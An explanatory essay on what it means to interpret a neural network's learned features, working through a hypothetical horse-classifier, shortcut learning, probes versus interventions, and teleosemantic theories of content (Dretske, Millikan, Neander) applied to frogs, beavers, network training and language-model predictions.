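# Interpreting Neural Network Features: The Model's Objective and Human Concepts

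## What is a learned feature, and what does it mean to interpret one?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "horse", through a long series of simple calculations. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in these calculations, adjusting them until the network produces the right outputs for a large set of examples. A large network has billions of these numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people decide how such a system learns but not what it learns.

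Interpretability researchers look inside a trained network for patterns of activity that recur across inputs. They treat each pattern, called a feature, as one item of information and label it with a word such as "horse", "truth" or "coffee". People can easily read too much into these labels, as a hypothetical example shows. A network takes a photograph and gives a probability to each of twenty categories, including "horse" and "car". Its builders want it to file new pictures for a picture library.

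### Activations, layers and the loss

The network consists of units, arranged in layers. For any one photograph each unit holds a single number, its activation. In the lowest layer the numbers are just the brightness of the pixels. A unit higher up multiplies each activation in the layer below by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function, often one that turns negative numbers into zero:

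$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_j$ is the constant and $\rho$ is the fixed function. All the activations of one layer form a vector $h(x)$ for the photograph $x$. In a plain network of this kind, the photograph can affect the output only through that vector.

Training starts from random weights and a set of photographs that people have already labelled. The loss is a number that measures how badly the output fits the label. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category, so a horse picture that gets "horse" at 0.6 costs 0.51, and at 0.9 it costs 0.11. Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. It works out, for every weight $w$, how the loss $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a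 small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the step size, and the procedure repeats this step over many batches of photographs. The rule strengthens any computation that lowers the loss on the current batch, and it doesn't refer to animals.

### Units, directions and latents

Researchers use the word "feature" for three kinds of object. The simplest is a single unit, which a researcher might label "horse" if the photographs that activate it most strongly show horses. This method often fails because many units respond strongly to unrelated things, such as horses and violins.

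A direction is a fixed combination of units, written as a vector $v$. A photograph's strength along it is the projection $v \cdot h(x)$, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products. With three units, $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $h(x) = (2, 5, 1)$, the projection is $1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2$. The middle unit's large activation doesn't affect the result because its entry in $v$ is 0. A layer has far more directions than units, and the superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this to represent more features in a layer than it has units, along directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat this as only a hypothesis, since units can respond to unrelated things even when there is room for one unit per feature.

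The third object is a latent, one of a set of units learned by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs the first network's activity using only a few active latents at a time. Each latent has a direction in the first network's layer, but training the second network produces it, and researchers dispute whether it is a feature of the first.

Definitions also differ in how much they require of a feature. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must both predict a concept and causally influence it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call any subspace of the activity a feature (a direction is the simplest case) and use experiments to determine whether it means anything. The looser definition is a better starting point, because under the stricter one, calling something a "horse feature" would already assume much of what needs to be shown.

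Let $v$ be a direction in a middle layer of the picture-filing network. A researcher has labelled $v$ "horse" because nearly all the photographs with the largest projections on it show horses.

### Four claims behind one label

The label may describe only what activates the direction, for example that pictures of horses have a high projection onto it and other pictures have a low one. The usual evidence is a set of the highest-scoring photographs, which depends on the photographs the researcher had available.

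The label may also mean that the activity can be used to tell whether the picture shows a horse. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activity. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activity carries information about the property in a form that a simple classifier can extract. This claim is broader than the one about activity, because a probe could still predict "horse" far better than chance from a direction that responded only to saddles. It also depends on which classifier is used. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view but need much more processing before a simple decoder could recover it.

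A stronger, causal reading is that activity along $v$ makes the network answer "horse". Researchers can test this with an intervention, which means changing the activity inside a network while it processes an input and leaving the rest of the computation as it was. If the output changes, the altered activity affects it, at least under the conditions of the test. For example, a researcher could add a multiple of $v$ to the activity for an empty field and see whether the probability of "horse" goes up.

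The probe can succeed where the intervention does nothing. Suppose the next layer computes its score for "horse" as $w \cdot h(x)$, with weights $w = (0.8, 1, -0.6)$. Adding any amount $c$ of the direction $v$ gives

$$w \cdot (h + cv) = w \cdot h + c\,(w \cdot v)$$

and $w \cdot v = 0.48 + 0 - 0.48 = 0$. With the activations above, the score is 6. Push the activity ten steps along $v$ and the activations become $(8, 5, 9)$, but the score is still 6. A probe might separate horses from everything else perfectly by reading $v$, and the answer "horse" would owe nothing to it. The score would rest on something else, here mostly on the middle unit.

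Trained networks carry information that their task does not require. Baker and colleagues cite an image network that learned only to name categories. A linear probe can find the object's pose in the network's middle layers, but not in the input or the output layer. The probe cannot show whether the network uses the pose. Interventions can also miss a feature that the network does use, since the network may have a second route to the same answer and removing the feature would then change nothing visible. Joshi and colleagues set out what each kind of evidence permits, using a language model that refuses harmful requests. If refusal correlates with the activity in a layer, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the activity affects refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show that the layer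 is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attacks.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared what activates a latent in a language model with how the latent affects the output. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of two versions of Gemma 2, an openly released model, and listed the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each latent's direction most favours as output. They then gave each latent two scores. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest triggers that appear on its list, and the output score measures how much more likely the listed tokens become when the latent is turned up. A latent in layer 8 responded to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of about 0.000005. When it was turned up very high, the model repeated the word "school". Another, in layer 22, had an input score of zero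 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up moderately gave a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. Few latents scored high on both. Those in the first half of the network scored mostly on input, and those in the last third mostly on output. Many in between scored low on both, perhaps because the scores miss roles that do not show up in single tokens.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that activates on text about business competition and pushes the model towards words about war. Its meaning, "war" as in trade war or bidding war, is clear only when its inputs and outputs are considered together. In their tests, descriptions based on activating text were generally better at capturing what activates a feature but worse at capturing what it does, and descriptions that combined both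 kinds of evidence did best overall. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, but whose activating inputs have no simple description. The difference between what activates a feature and what it does also matters in practice. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), picking the features that correlate best with a behaviour is not the best way to find the ones that change it.

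On this reading, high activity along $v$ represents the presence of a horse, which is a claim about the direction's content. Correlation cannot establish this, because $v$ correlates with horses, riders, hurdles and wet grass alike. Baker and colleagues make the same point about cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. By correlation alone, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a piece of texture, all at once.

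Correlation also cannot explain what it means for a feature to be wrong. If $v$ also responds to cows at dusk, its activity still carries good information about "horses or cows at dusk". Baker and colleagues discuss a face-selective area of the brain in the same way, supposing for the sake of argument that it responds to an electric socket exactly as it does to a face. This response is a mistake only if the area's task is to find other people, and not if its task is to detect "faces or face-like things". Calling a feature wrong therefore requires a standard, and there are several to choose from.

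### Right or wrong by what standard?

The choice matters for a real horse classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network, on a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both recognized horses well. The researchers then divided each model's score among the pixels of the picture. The network's large shares fell on the horse and rider, while the older model's fell on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's answer considerably but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

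Neural networks can also rely on shortcuts. The same network relied partly on the padding around the edge of the frame to identify aeroplanes. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained a neural detector on the horse photographs and found that it responded to tags, bars and fences. The paper notes that a model cannot detect that a cue which works in training will be unwanted later. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), audits have continued to find such shortcuts in accurate models, including medical ones.

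Suppose the invented network has the same flaw. Many of its training pictures of horses came from one agency, whose pictures all carry a tag and have a yellow cast. Every tagged picture in the training set showed a horse. The direction $v$ responds to the tag as well as to the animal, and this time later layers use it, both to raise the score for "horse" and to correct for the yellow cast. Someone then submits a photograph of a car from that agency, with the same tag and cast, and the activity along $v$ is high. Is that an error?

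| Standard | What would make high activity right | The tagged car |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Responding this way lowers the loss on the training pictures | Right: training favoured a response to the tag |
| Designers' purpose | The builders want this picture under "horse" | Wrong |
| Needs of later layers | The layers that read $v$ do their work properly with it high | Right for the colour correction, wrong for the "horse" score |
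| The network's own goal | High activity helps the network towards what it pursues | No verdict, unless the network pursues something |
| Facts about the scene | What the activity stands for is there | Wrong if it stands for a horse, right if it stands for the tag |

Some of these verdicts are less firm than they look in a table. The training objective favours responding to the tag in general, but the loss on this particular picture, with the label "car", would be high. The picture was not in the training set, so it is debatable whether the general tendency or the loss on this picture should count. What later layers need depends on what those layers are for, and something else has to determine that.

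The idea that a network has a goal of its own is more plausible for a program that acts over many steps than for one that only sorts pictures, where it seems far-fetched. Suppose the same layers were part of a program that searches archives, and training had rewarded the program for each horse picture it retrieved. If it ended up pursuing tagged pictures, high activity on the tagged car would help it get them.

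Judging $v$ by the facts about the scene is different from judging it by the designers' purpose, since the library might well want a rocking horse filed under "horse" even though there is no horse in the room. But the facts can show that $v$ is wrong only once someone has settled what its activity stands for. The label "horse" does not settle this, because it came from a person looking at a gallery. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about a feature that researchers call a "borzoi detector", after the breed of dog. They say that the name reflects a human choice and that other descriptions may fit the same evidence.

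Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the horse pictures by which parts of each picture the older model's score came from. They found four patterns, all covered by the word "horse": a horse with its rider; hurdles and other riding equipment; a tag on an upright picture; and a tag on a wide one. A network may also group pictures in a way that no human word describes, because a concept, in the sense of a reusable way of grouping cases, need not be a human one.

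Two questions remain about the direction $v$ and any other labeled feature. By what standard, if any, is the feature's activity right or wrong? Is "horse" the distinction the network uses, or only the closest one that people have a word for?

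## What makes a representation wrong?

Philosophers have asked since the 1980s what makes an animal's or a person's brain state right or wrong. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the problem with someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The person's brain state has the content "cat", but its target on this occasion, the thing in view, is the paper. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between the target and the content.

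The definition works only if something determines a representation's content. A person can explain that the paper looked like a cat, but a frog cannot, so something else must determine the content of its states. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim as showing how the inner states of a purely physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact", which rules out content that depends on an observer's choice of label.

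### Correlation leaves no room for error

Imagine a foal in a pasture with horses and cows. The sight of a horse puts the foal's brain into a certain state, H, and H makes the foal follow the animal in front of it. One dark night a cow triggers H, and the foal follows the cow. Most people would say that the foal has mistaken the cow for a horse.

The simplest theory is that H means "horse" because it goes with horses. Fred Dretske worked this idea out in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In the version he later used, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its 2022 revision, a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ holds and

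$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

given certain background conditions. Indication in this sense cannot go wrong, because where $C$ does not hold, $R$ does not indicate it.

Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1987 that this definition rules out mistakes. Suppose a horse is in view on 99 of every 100 occasions when H occurs, and a cow at night on the other one. Then $P(\text{horse} \mid H)$ is 0.99, while $P(\text{horse or cow at night} \mid H)$ is 1. By the definition, H indicates "horse or cow at night", so a foal that follows the cow has made no mistake. Any other animal that triggers H joins the list in the same way. This is called the disjunction problem because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

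Lowering the required probability to 0.95 would let "horse" back in, but the longer content would stay, because for any two conditions $A$ and $B$

$$P(A \text{ or } B \mid R) \ge P(A \mid R)$$

Whenever "horse" passes the test, "horse or cow at night" passes too. Choosing the content that correlates best would be even worse, because "horse or cow at night" fits the record perfectly.

Correlation also doesn't determine how far out in the world a representation's content lies. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the example of a brain state that a dog triggers. The light the dog reflects and the image on the retina are part of the same causal chain, and the correlation gives no reason to choose the dog over either of them. Baker and colleagues illustrate the problem of error with an imagined person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first, this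 person reaches left for things on the right. Their visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, even though their visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

One fix is to count only what triggers H under good conditions, such as daylight and a clear view. But it is hard to pick out the good conditions without first assuming that H means "horse". If H meant "cow at night", darkness would be a good condition. A more promising definition calls conditions good when they let the visual system do its job, but then the theory needs an account of what that job is.

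### Functions that can fail

Teleosemantics takes its account of function from biology. The pineal gland, for example, has the function of secreting melatonin. Most teleosemanticists favour reading this as a claim about history, which says that animals still have pineal glands because earlier ones secreted melatonin and this helped the animals survive and reproduce. In 1991, Karen Neander defined an organ's function along these lines, as whatever earlier organs of its type did that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind them.

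An organ keeps its function even when it cannot perform it. A damaged pineal gland that secretes nothing still has the function of secreting melatonin, which is why a biologist can call it damaged. A biologist could not make that judgement from a list of what the gland actually does. The judgement compares the gland with the past performance that explains why it exists, and does not imply that anyone ought to do anything about it.

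Suppose that following horses kept the foal's ancestors with the herd, and that selection favoured the mechanism behind H for this reason. The mechanism's past success depended on a horse being present when H occurred. H is wrong when a cow triggers it because that condition is missing. The content of H doesn't include "cow at night" because following cows at night never helped to preserve the mechanism.

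This solution has difficulty with constant error, because a type of state that has never been right cannot owe its existence to having been right. Mendelovici (2012) raises this objection in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, using the example of colour. Objects may not have the kind of colours people seem to see, in which case colour experience is always wrong in the same way. She argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's cannot easily allow for this. Marc Artiga replies in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) that teleosemantics can handle most cases of constant error, and that the cases it cannot handle do not count against it. The easy cases are those in which the type of state was once right but circumstances have changed. For example, a foal that moves to a farm with only cows could be wrong every day for the rest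 of its life.

### From function to content

Teleosemanticists agree that function makes error possible, but disagree about whose function matters and how it determines content. Dretske's later view adds function to his notion of indication, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He recognised a difficulty with this in 1986, which he illustrated with marine bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria respond to magnetic north and so steer them down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets have misrepresented their surroundings if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, since following the field led the bacteria to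 the sediment.

Dretske's answer was that a creature has determinate content only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing. Because it could keep learning, no fixed list of nearby signals would cover everything its internal state correlates with, but the distant thing would stay the same. Critics doubt that this works, and it seems to imply that an animal's innate senses can't be in error. Dretske appears to have later dropped the requirement for content in general. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

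Ruth Millikan, who published her theory in 1984, starts from what happens after a state occurs. On her account a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which does something further with it. Its content is the condition that must hold if the consumer is to do its job in the way that explains why consumers of this kind exist. One of her examples is the beaver that slaps the water with its tail, at which other beavers dive for cover. In the past, diving after a splash helped beavers when there was danger at that place and time, so the rule connecting signal and content is

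$$\text{splash at place } l \text{ and time } t \;\longmapsto\; \text{danger at place } l \text{ and time } t$$

The honey bee's dance follows a richer rule of the same kind, in which the length and direction of one part correspond to the distance and direction of nectar.

A beaver's splash can mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms. Suppose that diving uses one unit of a beaver's energy, that diving from a real predator saves a hundred, and that only one splash in twenty is a true alarm. Diving then saves five units on average for each unit used, so selection will preserve it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies similar reasoning to vervet monkeys in Kenya, which run into trees at one call, look up at a second and look down at a third. The calls are true if there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, because that is when each response helps a monkey survive.

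Neander looks instead at the system that produces a representation. Sensory systems have the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and on her theory a sensory state represents the thing it is the proper response to. A visual system responds to the light an object reflects as well as to the object, so she adds a second condition to determine which of the two the state represents. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse, so the state represents the object.

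Selection can favour only responses that the ancestors could produce, and this limits the contents that Neander's theory can assign. On Millikan's theory, H means "horse", provided that following helped only when there was a horse to follow. On Neander's, H's meaning depends on what the foal's eyes and brain can detect. If they respond to a large four-legged outline, H means roughly that. The cow has that outline too, so following it is bad luck for the foal but not an error by its visual system.

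### The frog and the pellet

The case philosophers have argued about most comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded the activity of single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. For each fibre, they looked for the kind of stimulus that produced the most activity, then for the aspect of that stimulus that mattered, meaning that changing the rest made little difference. Each fibre is connected to many receptor cells across a fair-sized patch of the retina. The researchers found that the fibre responds mostly to the local pattern of light and dark within that patch, rather than to brightness itself. They sorted the fibres into four types, which carry information about the image to the brain in parallel. This information matters to the frog because it hunts on land by sight, with eyes that do not turn to follow prey.

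Philosophers usually discuss a simplified version of the frog. Any suitably small, dark, moving object puts its visual system into a state that makes its tongue shoot out. Lead pellets trigger this response just as flies do. Recordings from the frog's nerve fibres show what excites them, but not whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the system that catches prey, and its function is to feed the frog. Ancestral frogs benefited from snapping when food of any species was in front of them, so the state means "frog food here, now". On Neander's theory, the state means "something small, dark and moving", because a frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Manolo Martínez argues for a content closer to "fly". He looks for a cluster of properties that naturally occur together and that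 explains why small, dark, moving objects are so often nutritious. Nicholas Agar combines appearance and benefit in "small, dark, moving frog food".

The contents differ on more cases than the pellet. The table adds an edible beetle that looks and moves like a fly, and an edible pale grub that lies still. A healthy frog would ignore the grub, so for that column we assume that a fault in the frog's brain has produced the state.

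| Content of the frog's state | Moving pellet | Edible beetle | Motionless pale grub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Fly (Martínez) | Error | Error | Error |
| Small, dark, moving frog food (Agar) | Error | Correct | Error |

Neander's account does allow the frog to be wrong. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including an experimenter's hand and their own limbs.

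Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is the best-known argument against Millikan's choice. The kimu are imaginary creatures, all colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them. On Millikan's theory, B means something like "no snorf here". Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, it would happily walk in among them. Pietroski concludes that B represents red, as Neander's theory also implies.

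Millikan accepts the consequence. In her view, a state can represent a property other than the one that causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could not think of something as food, since it cannot see that the thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. That is a good defence if we assign contents to make behaviour look reasonable, but a scientist who wants to know how the kimu's vision works has a different purpose.

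Peter Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) argues that intuitions about frogs are a poor guide and proposes testing empirically whether the contents a theory assigns fit the science of perception. The mainstream view in that science is that vision represents surface features such as shape and movement before anything deeper, which favours the content "small, dark and moving". Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) makes the related objection that theories tying content to benefit assign contents that do not match those animal behaviour researchers attribute on independent grounds.

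Another objection led Millikan to rely on the producer as well. A fly does not help a frog if the fly is infected or a crow is nearby, so her theory seems to imply that the frog's state means "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", with endless further conditions. She replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing states with this content only if it received signals carrying that information, which it does not. This reply blocks the endless content but moves her closer to Neander, because what the producer can detect now limits what the state can mean. Millikan rejects the common reading of her theory on which the consumer alone fixes the content. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a short paper that returns to the example, "Teleosemantics and the Frogs", published in *Mind & Language* in February 2024.

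### Functions from learning and feedback

The foal, the beaver and the frog owe their functions to evolution, but most teleosemanticists allow other sources. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, varitel semantics, works this out in most detail. It requires a system to produce an outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes just about qualifies, but one that closes them only when the temperature changes does not. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must also have stabilized the outcome, though deliberate design can take the place of such a history. Finally, the system must produce the outcome through inner parts that stand in some useful relation to the world. The parts might correlate with things outside, or the relations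 among them might mirror relations among things outside, as on a map.

For example, suppose that a pigeon gets grain for pecking a key while a green light is on. No ancestor of the pigeon ever gained anything from green lights. The grain makes the pecking more frequent, until the bird has an inner state that correlates with the light and causes the peck. This correlation explains why pecking has produced grain, so the state gets its content from the bird's own past rather than from evolution. If a turquoise lamp triggers the state when no grain is available, the state is wrong.

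Landau and Keren report that, on Shea's view, the states of a creature that comes into being by accident, with no history, have no settled content at first but acquire it as the creature learns from feedback. They suggest that the states of artificial systems might acquire content in the same way, although it is unclear whether training a network supplies the right kind of feedback. Shea's theory also does not require a clean division between producers and consumers of representations, so it suits systems whose parts are densely connected.

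Some critics think Shea's requirements are too weak because systems that represent nothing can meet them. The theory also doesn't remove the frog's problem. When a green light comes on while the grain hopper is empty, the pigeon's state is correct if it means "green light" and wrong if it means "grain available". The pigeon's learning history doesn't settle which meaning is right, because it includes both the light and the grain.

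### What the indeterminacy objection leaves standing

Fodor used the frog example to object to teleosemantics as a whole. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies are small, dark, moving things, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies was then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so the history of selection seems to support both descriptions of what the mechanism is for. If whoever is describing the frog can choose between them, the content of the frog's representation again depends on an observer's label.

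Neander describes a version that does not depend on this coincidence. In her example, a change in haemoglobin spreads through a herd of antelopes. The changed haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the animals graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, so they are healthier and have more young. Each of these effects helped the change to spread, so each has a claim to be its function. The frog's mechanism has a similar chain of effects. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and eating them helped it survive.

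On Neander's theory, the content is the link in the chain to which the visual system is causally sensitive, and on Millikan's it is the link that the prey-catching system needs. Martínez argues that Millikan's theory still leaves content indeterminate, and Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* finds that it narrows the options but leaves more than one. Even if each theory succeeds on its own terms, the history contains every link and does not favour one over the others. The reason for preferring one has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from what the content is supposed to explain. "Small, dark and moving" helps explain how the frog's vision works, and "frog food" helps explain why snapping keeps frogs alive.

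Frances Egan makes a more general complaint in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* She argues that none of the theories based on information or function picks out contents as fine-grained as mental representation seems to need. For example, whatever relation connects a mental state with cows also connects it with brief stages in the lives of cows. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan grants that what selection has selected for is often vague, but holds that the vagueness is "local, not holistic" and that most contents are determinate within fairly narrow limits. In 2021, Karl Bergman accepted that what the frog's mental state represents is indeterminate and compared this to ordinary vagueness. He argued that the indeterminacy need not spread to human beliefs, and that it would explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog.

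The indeterminacy is less serious than the disjunction problem. If a state means whatever it correlates with, it is never wrong, no matter what triggers it. But every content in the table makes it an error for a brain-damaged frog to snap at its own leg. Whether snapping at the pellet is an error depends on the content. To call the frog wrong there, one has to defend a choice between what its visual system can detect and what its prey-catching system needs.

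## Does training give a network's features their own standard of correctness?

Training gave the picture-filing network a history comparable to natural selection. Frogs have prey detectors because earlier detectors helped to catch food, and similarly, the weights behind the horse direction $v$ have their present values because those values lowered the loss. Teleosemanticists usually accept functions that come from natural selection or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "some other similar process". If training is similar enough, features have functions that they can fail to perform, regardless of how a researcher labels them.

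The case looks strongest at the level of a single unit. Write $z_j$ for the total that unit $j$ receives, so that $a_j = \rho(z_j)$. The quantity that gradient descent uses to adjust the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\,\rho'(z_j)\,a_i$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial a_j$ is the rate at which the loss on this picture changes as unit $j$ becomes more active. If more activity lowers the loss on horse pictures and raises it on car pictures, training shifts the weights so that the unit becomes more active on horses and less active on cars. After many thousands of steps, the unit responds to horses because doing so lowered the loss. The same explanation applies when the feature is a direction rather than a single unit.

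Suppose the finished unit also responds to cows at dusk, which hardly ever appeared in the training pictures. Someone who knew only what activates the unit would have to say it represents "horse or cow at dusk", which is the disjunction problem again. But during training, the response to horses lowered the loss, which explains why the unit has the weights it does. The response to cows is a side effect, like the thumping of a heart as it pumps. On this view, the response to cows is a malfunction, however regularly it happens, and a researcher who wants to know what a feature represents has to study the training as well as the finished network.

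Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make this case for language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next token of a text. They compare the weights to biological traits. Training retains configurations of weights that reduce prediction error, and a configuration's function is its role in reducing that error. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, so Goldstein and Levinstein hypothesize that content belongs to the temporary activity the weights produce for a particular text.

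The tagged car is harder for this account than the cow, because responding to the tag itself lowered the loss and so was not a by-product. A defender can answer that responding to the tag helped only because a horse was in the picture, just as the bacteria's magnets helped only because magnetic north led to sediment. But the loss compares the network's output with a label that a person attached to the picture, so a mule labelled as a horse would have changed the weights as much as a real horse did. The tag, the label and the horse were all connected in training, and one could argue that training kept $v$ for any of them.

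### A detector that is wrong most of the time

Even where the content is clear, training need not favour accuracy. Imagine a network that watches a road and sounds an alarm when a horse has strayed onto it. Its training loss charges 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a missed horse and nothing for a correct response. If the probability of a horse, given the image, is $p$, sounding the alarm costs $1-p$ on average and staying silent costs $9p$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

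$$1 - p < 9p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{1}{1+9} = 0.1$$

On a foggy evening, $p$ might be 0.2. The average loss is then 0.8 if the detector fires and 1.8 if it stays silent. Over a hundred such evenings, a detector that always fires raises eighty false alarms, for a total loss of 80, while one that never fires misses twenty horses, for a total loss of 180. Training on this loss would push the network towards firing on such evenings, even though most of the alarms would be false.

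Millikan's treatment of the beaver's splash suggests that the alarms with no horse are errors. The alarm makes drivers brake, and braking is worthwhile only when there is a horse, so the detector's activity means "horse on the road" and is false four times in five. Yet the detector is working exactly as it was trained to. Someone who finds that odd could give the activity a weaker content, such as "at least one chance in ten of a horse", which would be true on all hundred evenings. The training history fits both contents equally well, because both lead to the same threshold.

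How later parts of the system use the activity might decide between the stronger and weaker contents. If the activity only switches on the alarm, there is little reason to prefer the weaker content. If a further layer combines the activity with the signal from a second camera and treats it as weak evidence, the weaker content explains more of what the system does. In either case, the fact that firing does little harm doesn't make it true that a horse is on the road.

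### What predictions about text can be about

The gap is wider in language models, because their training data consist of what people have written about the world. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to a simple case. An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word inside a network. In a lecture on the same subject, Mallory took as his example Word2Vec, an algorithm that Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. One version of it goes through a large body of text and, for each word, tries to predict the words within a few places of it. Each word $w$ has a vector $r_w$, each possible neighbour $c$ has a vector $s_c$, and the predicted probability is

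$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(s_c \cdot r_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'} \cdot r_w)}$$

Training raises the probability the model assigns to each word's actual neighbours in the text. "Coffee" and "tea" end up with similar vectors because both appear near "cup" and "drink".

Mallory argues that the descriptive content of such an embedding is a set of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. This makes sense on a consumer-based theory, since the calculation that uses the vector does its job when the vector matches those contexts. So the vector for "coffee" describes how the word is used, not the drink. Mallory classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's name for states that describe and direct at once, as a beaver's splash both signals danger and makes other beavers dive. He also thinks embeddings resemble the bee's dance, because a given change in the vector corresponds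 to a given change in the content. He distinguishes the content of a whole embedding from the contents of its features, so a single direction could be about something narrower.

On Mallory's analysis, an embedding can be wrong if, for instance, a rare word appeared in training only in atypical sentences, but it is not wrong just because it reflects a false belief that many writers share.

A second calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that a sentence about bullfighting breaks off just before the writer names what angers the bull. In 70% of texts the next word is "red", which is false, and in the other 30% it is "movement", which is true. A model that gives probability $q$ to "red" and the rest to "movement" has an average loss of

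$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q = 0.7$, so the best prediction matches the proportions in the texts. Its loss is 0.61 nats (the unit of loss when using the natural logarithm). A model that put 99% probability on the truth would have a loss of 3.23 nats, more than five times as much. Gradient descent would move such a model away from the truth until it predicted 70/30, so a prediction can be optimal for the loss without being true.

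The model may still have an internal state that tracks the truth. Suppose that a quarter of the texts are reference works, which tell the truth about the bull nine times in ten, and that the rest get it wrong nine times in ten. The falsehood still appears in 70% of texts. But a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can give the falsehood a probability of 10% in reference works and 90% in the rest, which reduces its loss from 0.61 to 0.33 nats. It could memorise both sets of odds for a single sentence, but across many thousands of sentences it might take less capacity to have one state for which answer is true and another for how careful the writer is.

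Goldstein and Levinstein use a general version of this argument against the claim that language models are only "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns of words without representing anything. They point out that a model can predict the words of a physics textbook more easily if it represents some physics, so training on prediction can select for states that track the world.

This is difficult to apply to truth. When careful writers are mistaken, a state that tracks what they write predicts the text better, and so lowers the loss more, than one that tracks the facts. Researchers use probes to investigate whether real models contain a state for truth, but the loss alone gives them no reason to expect a state that tracks truth rather than informed opinion.

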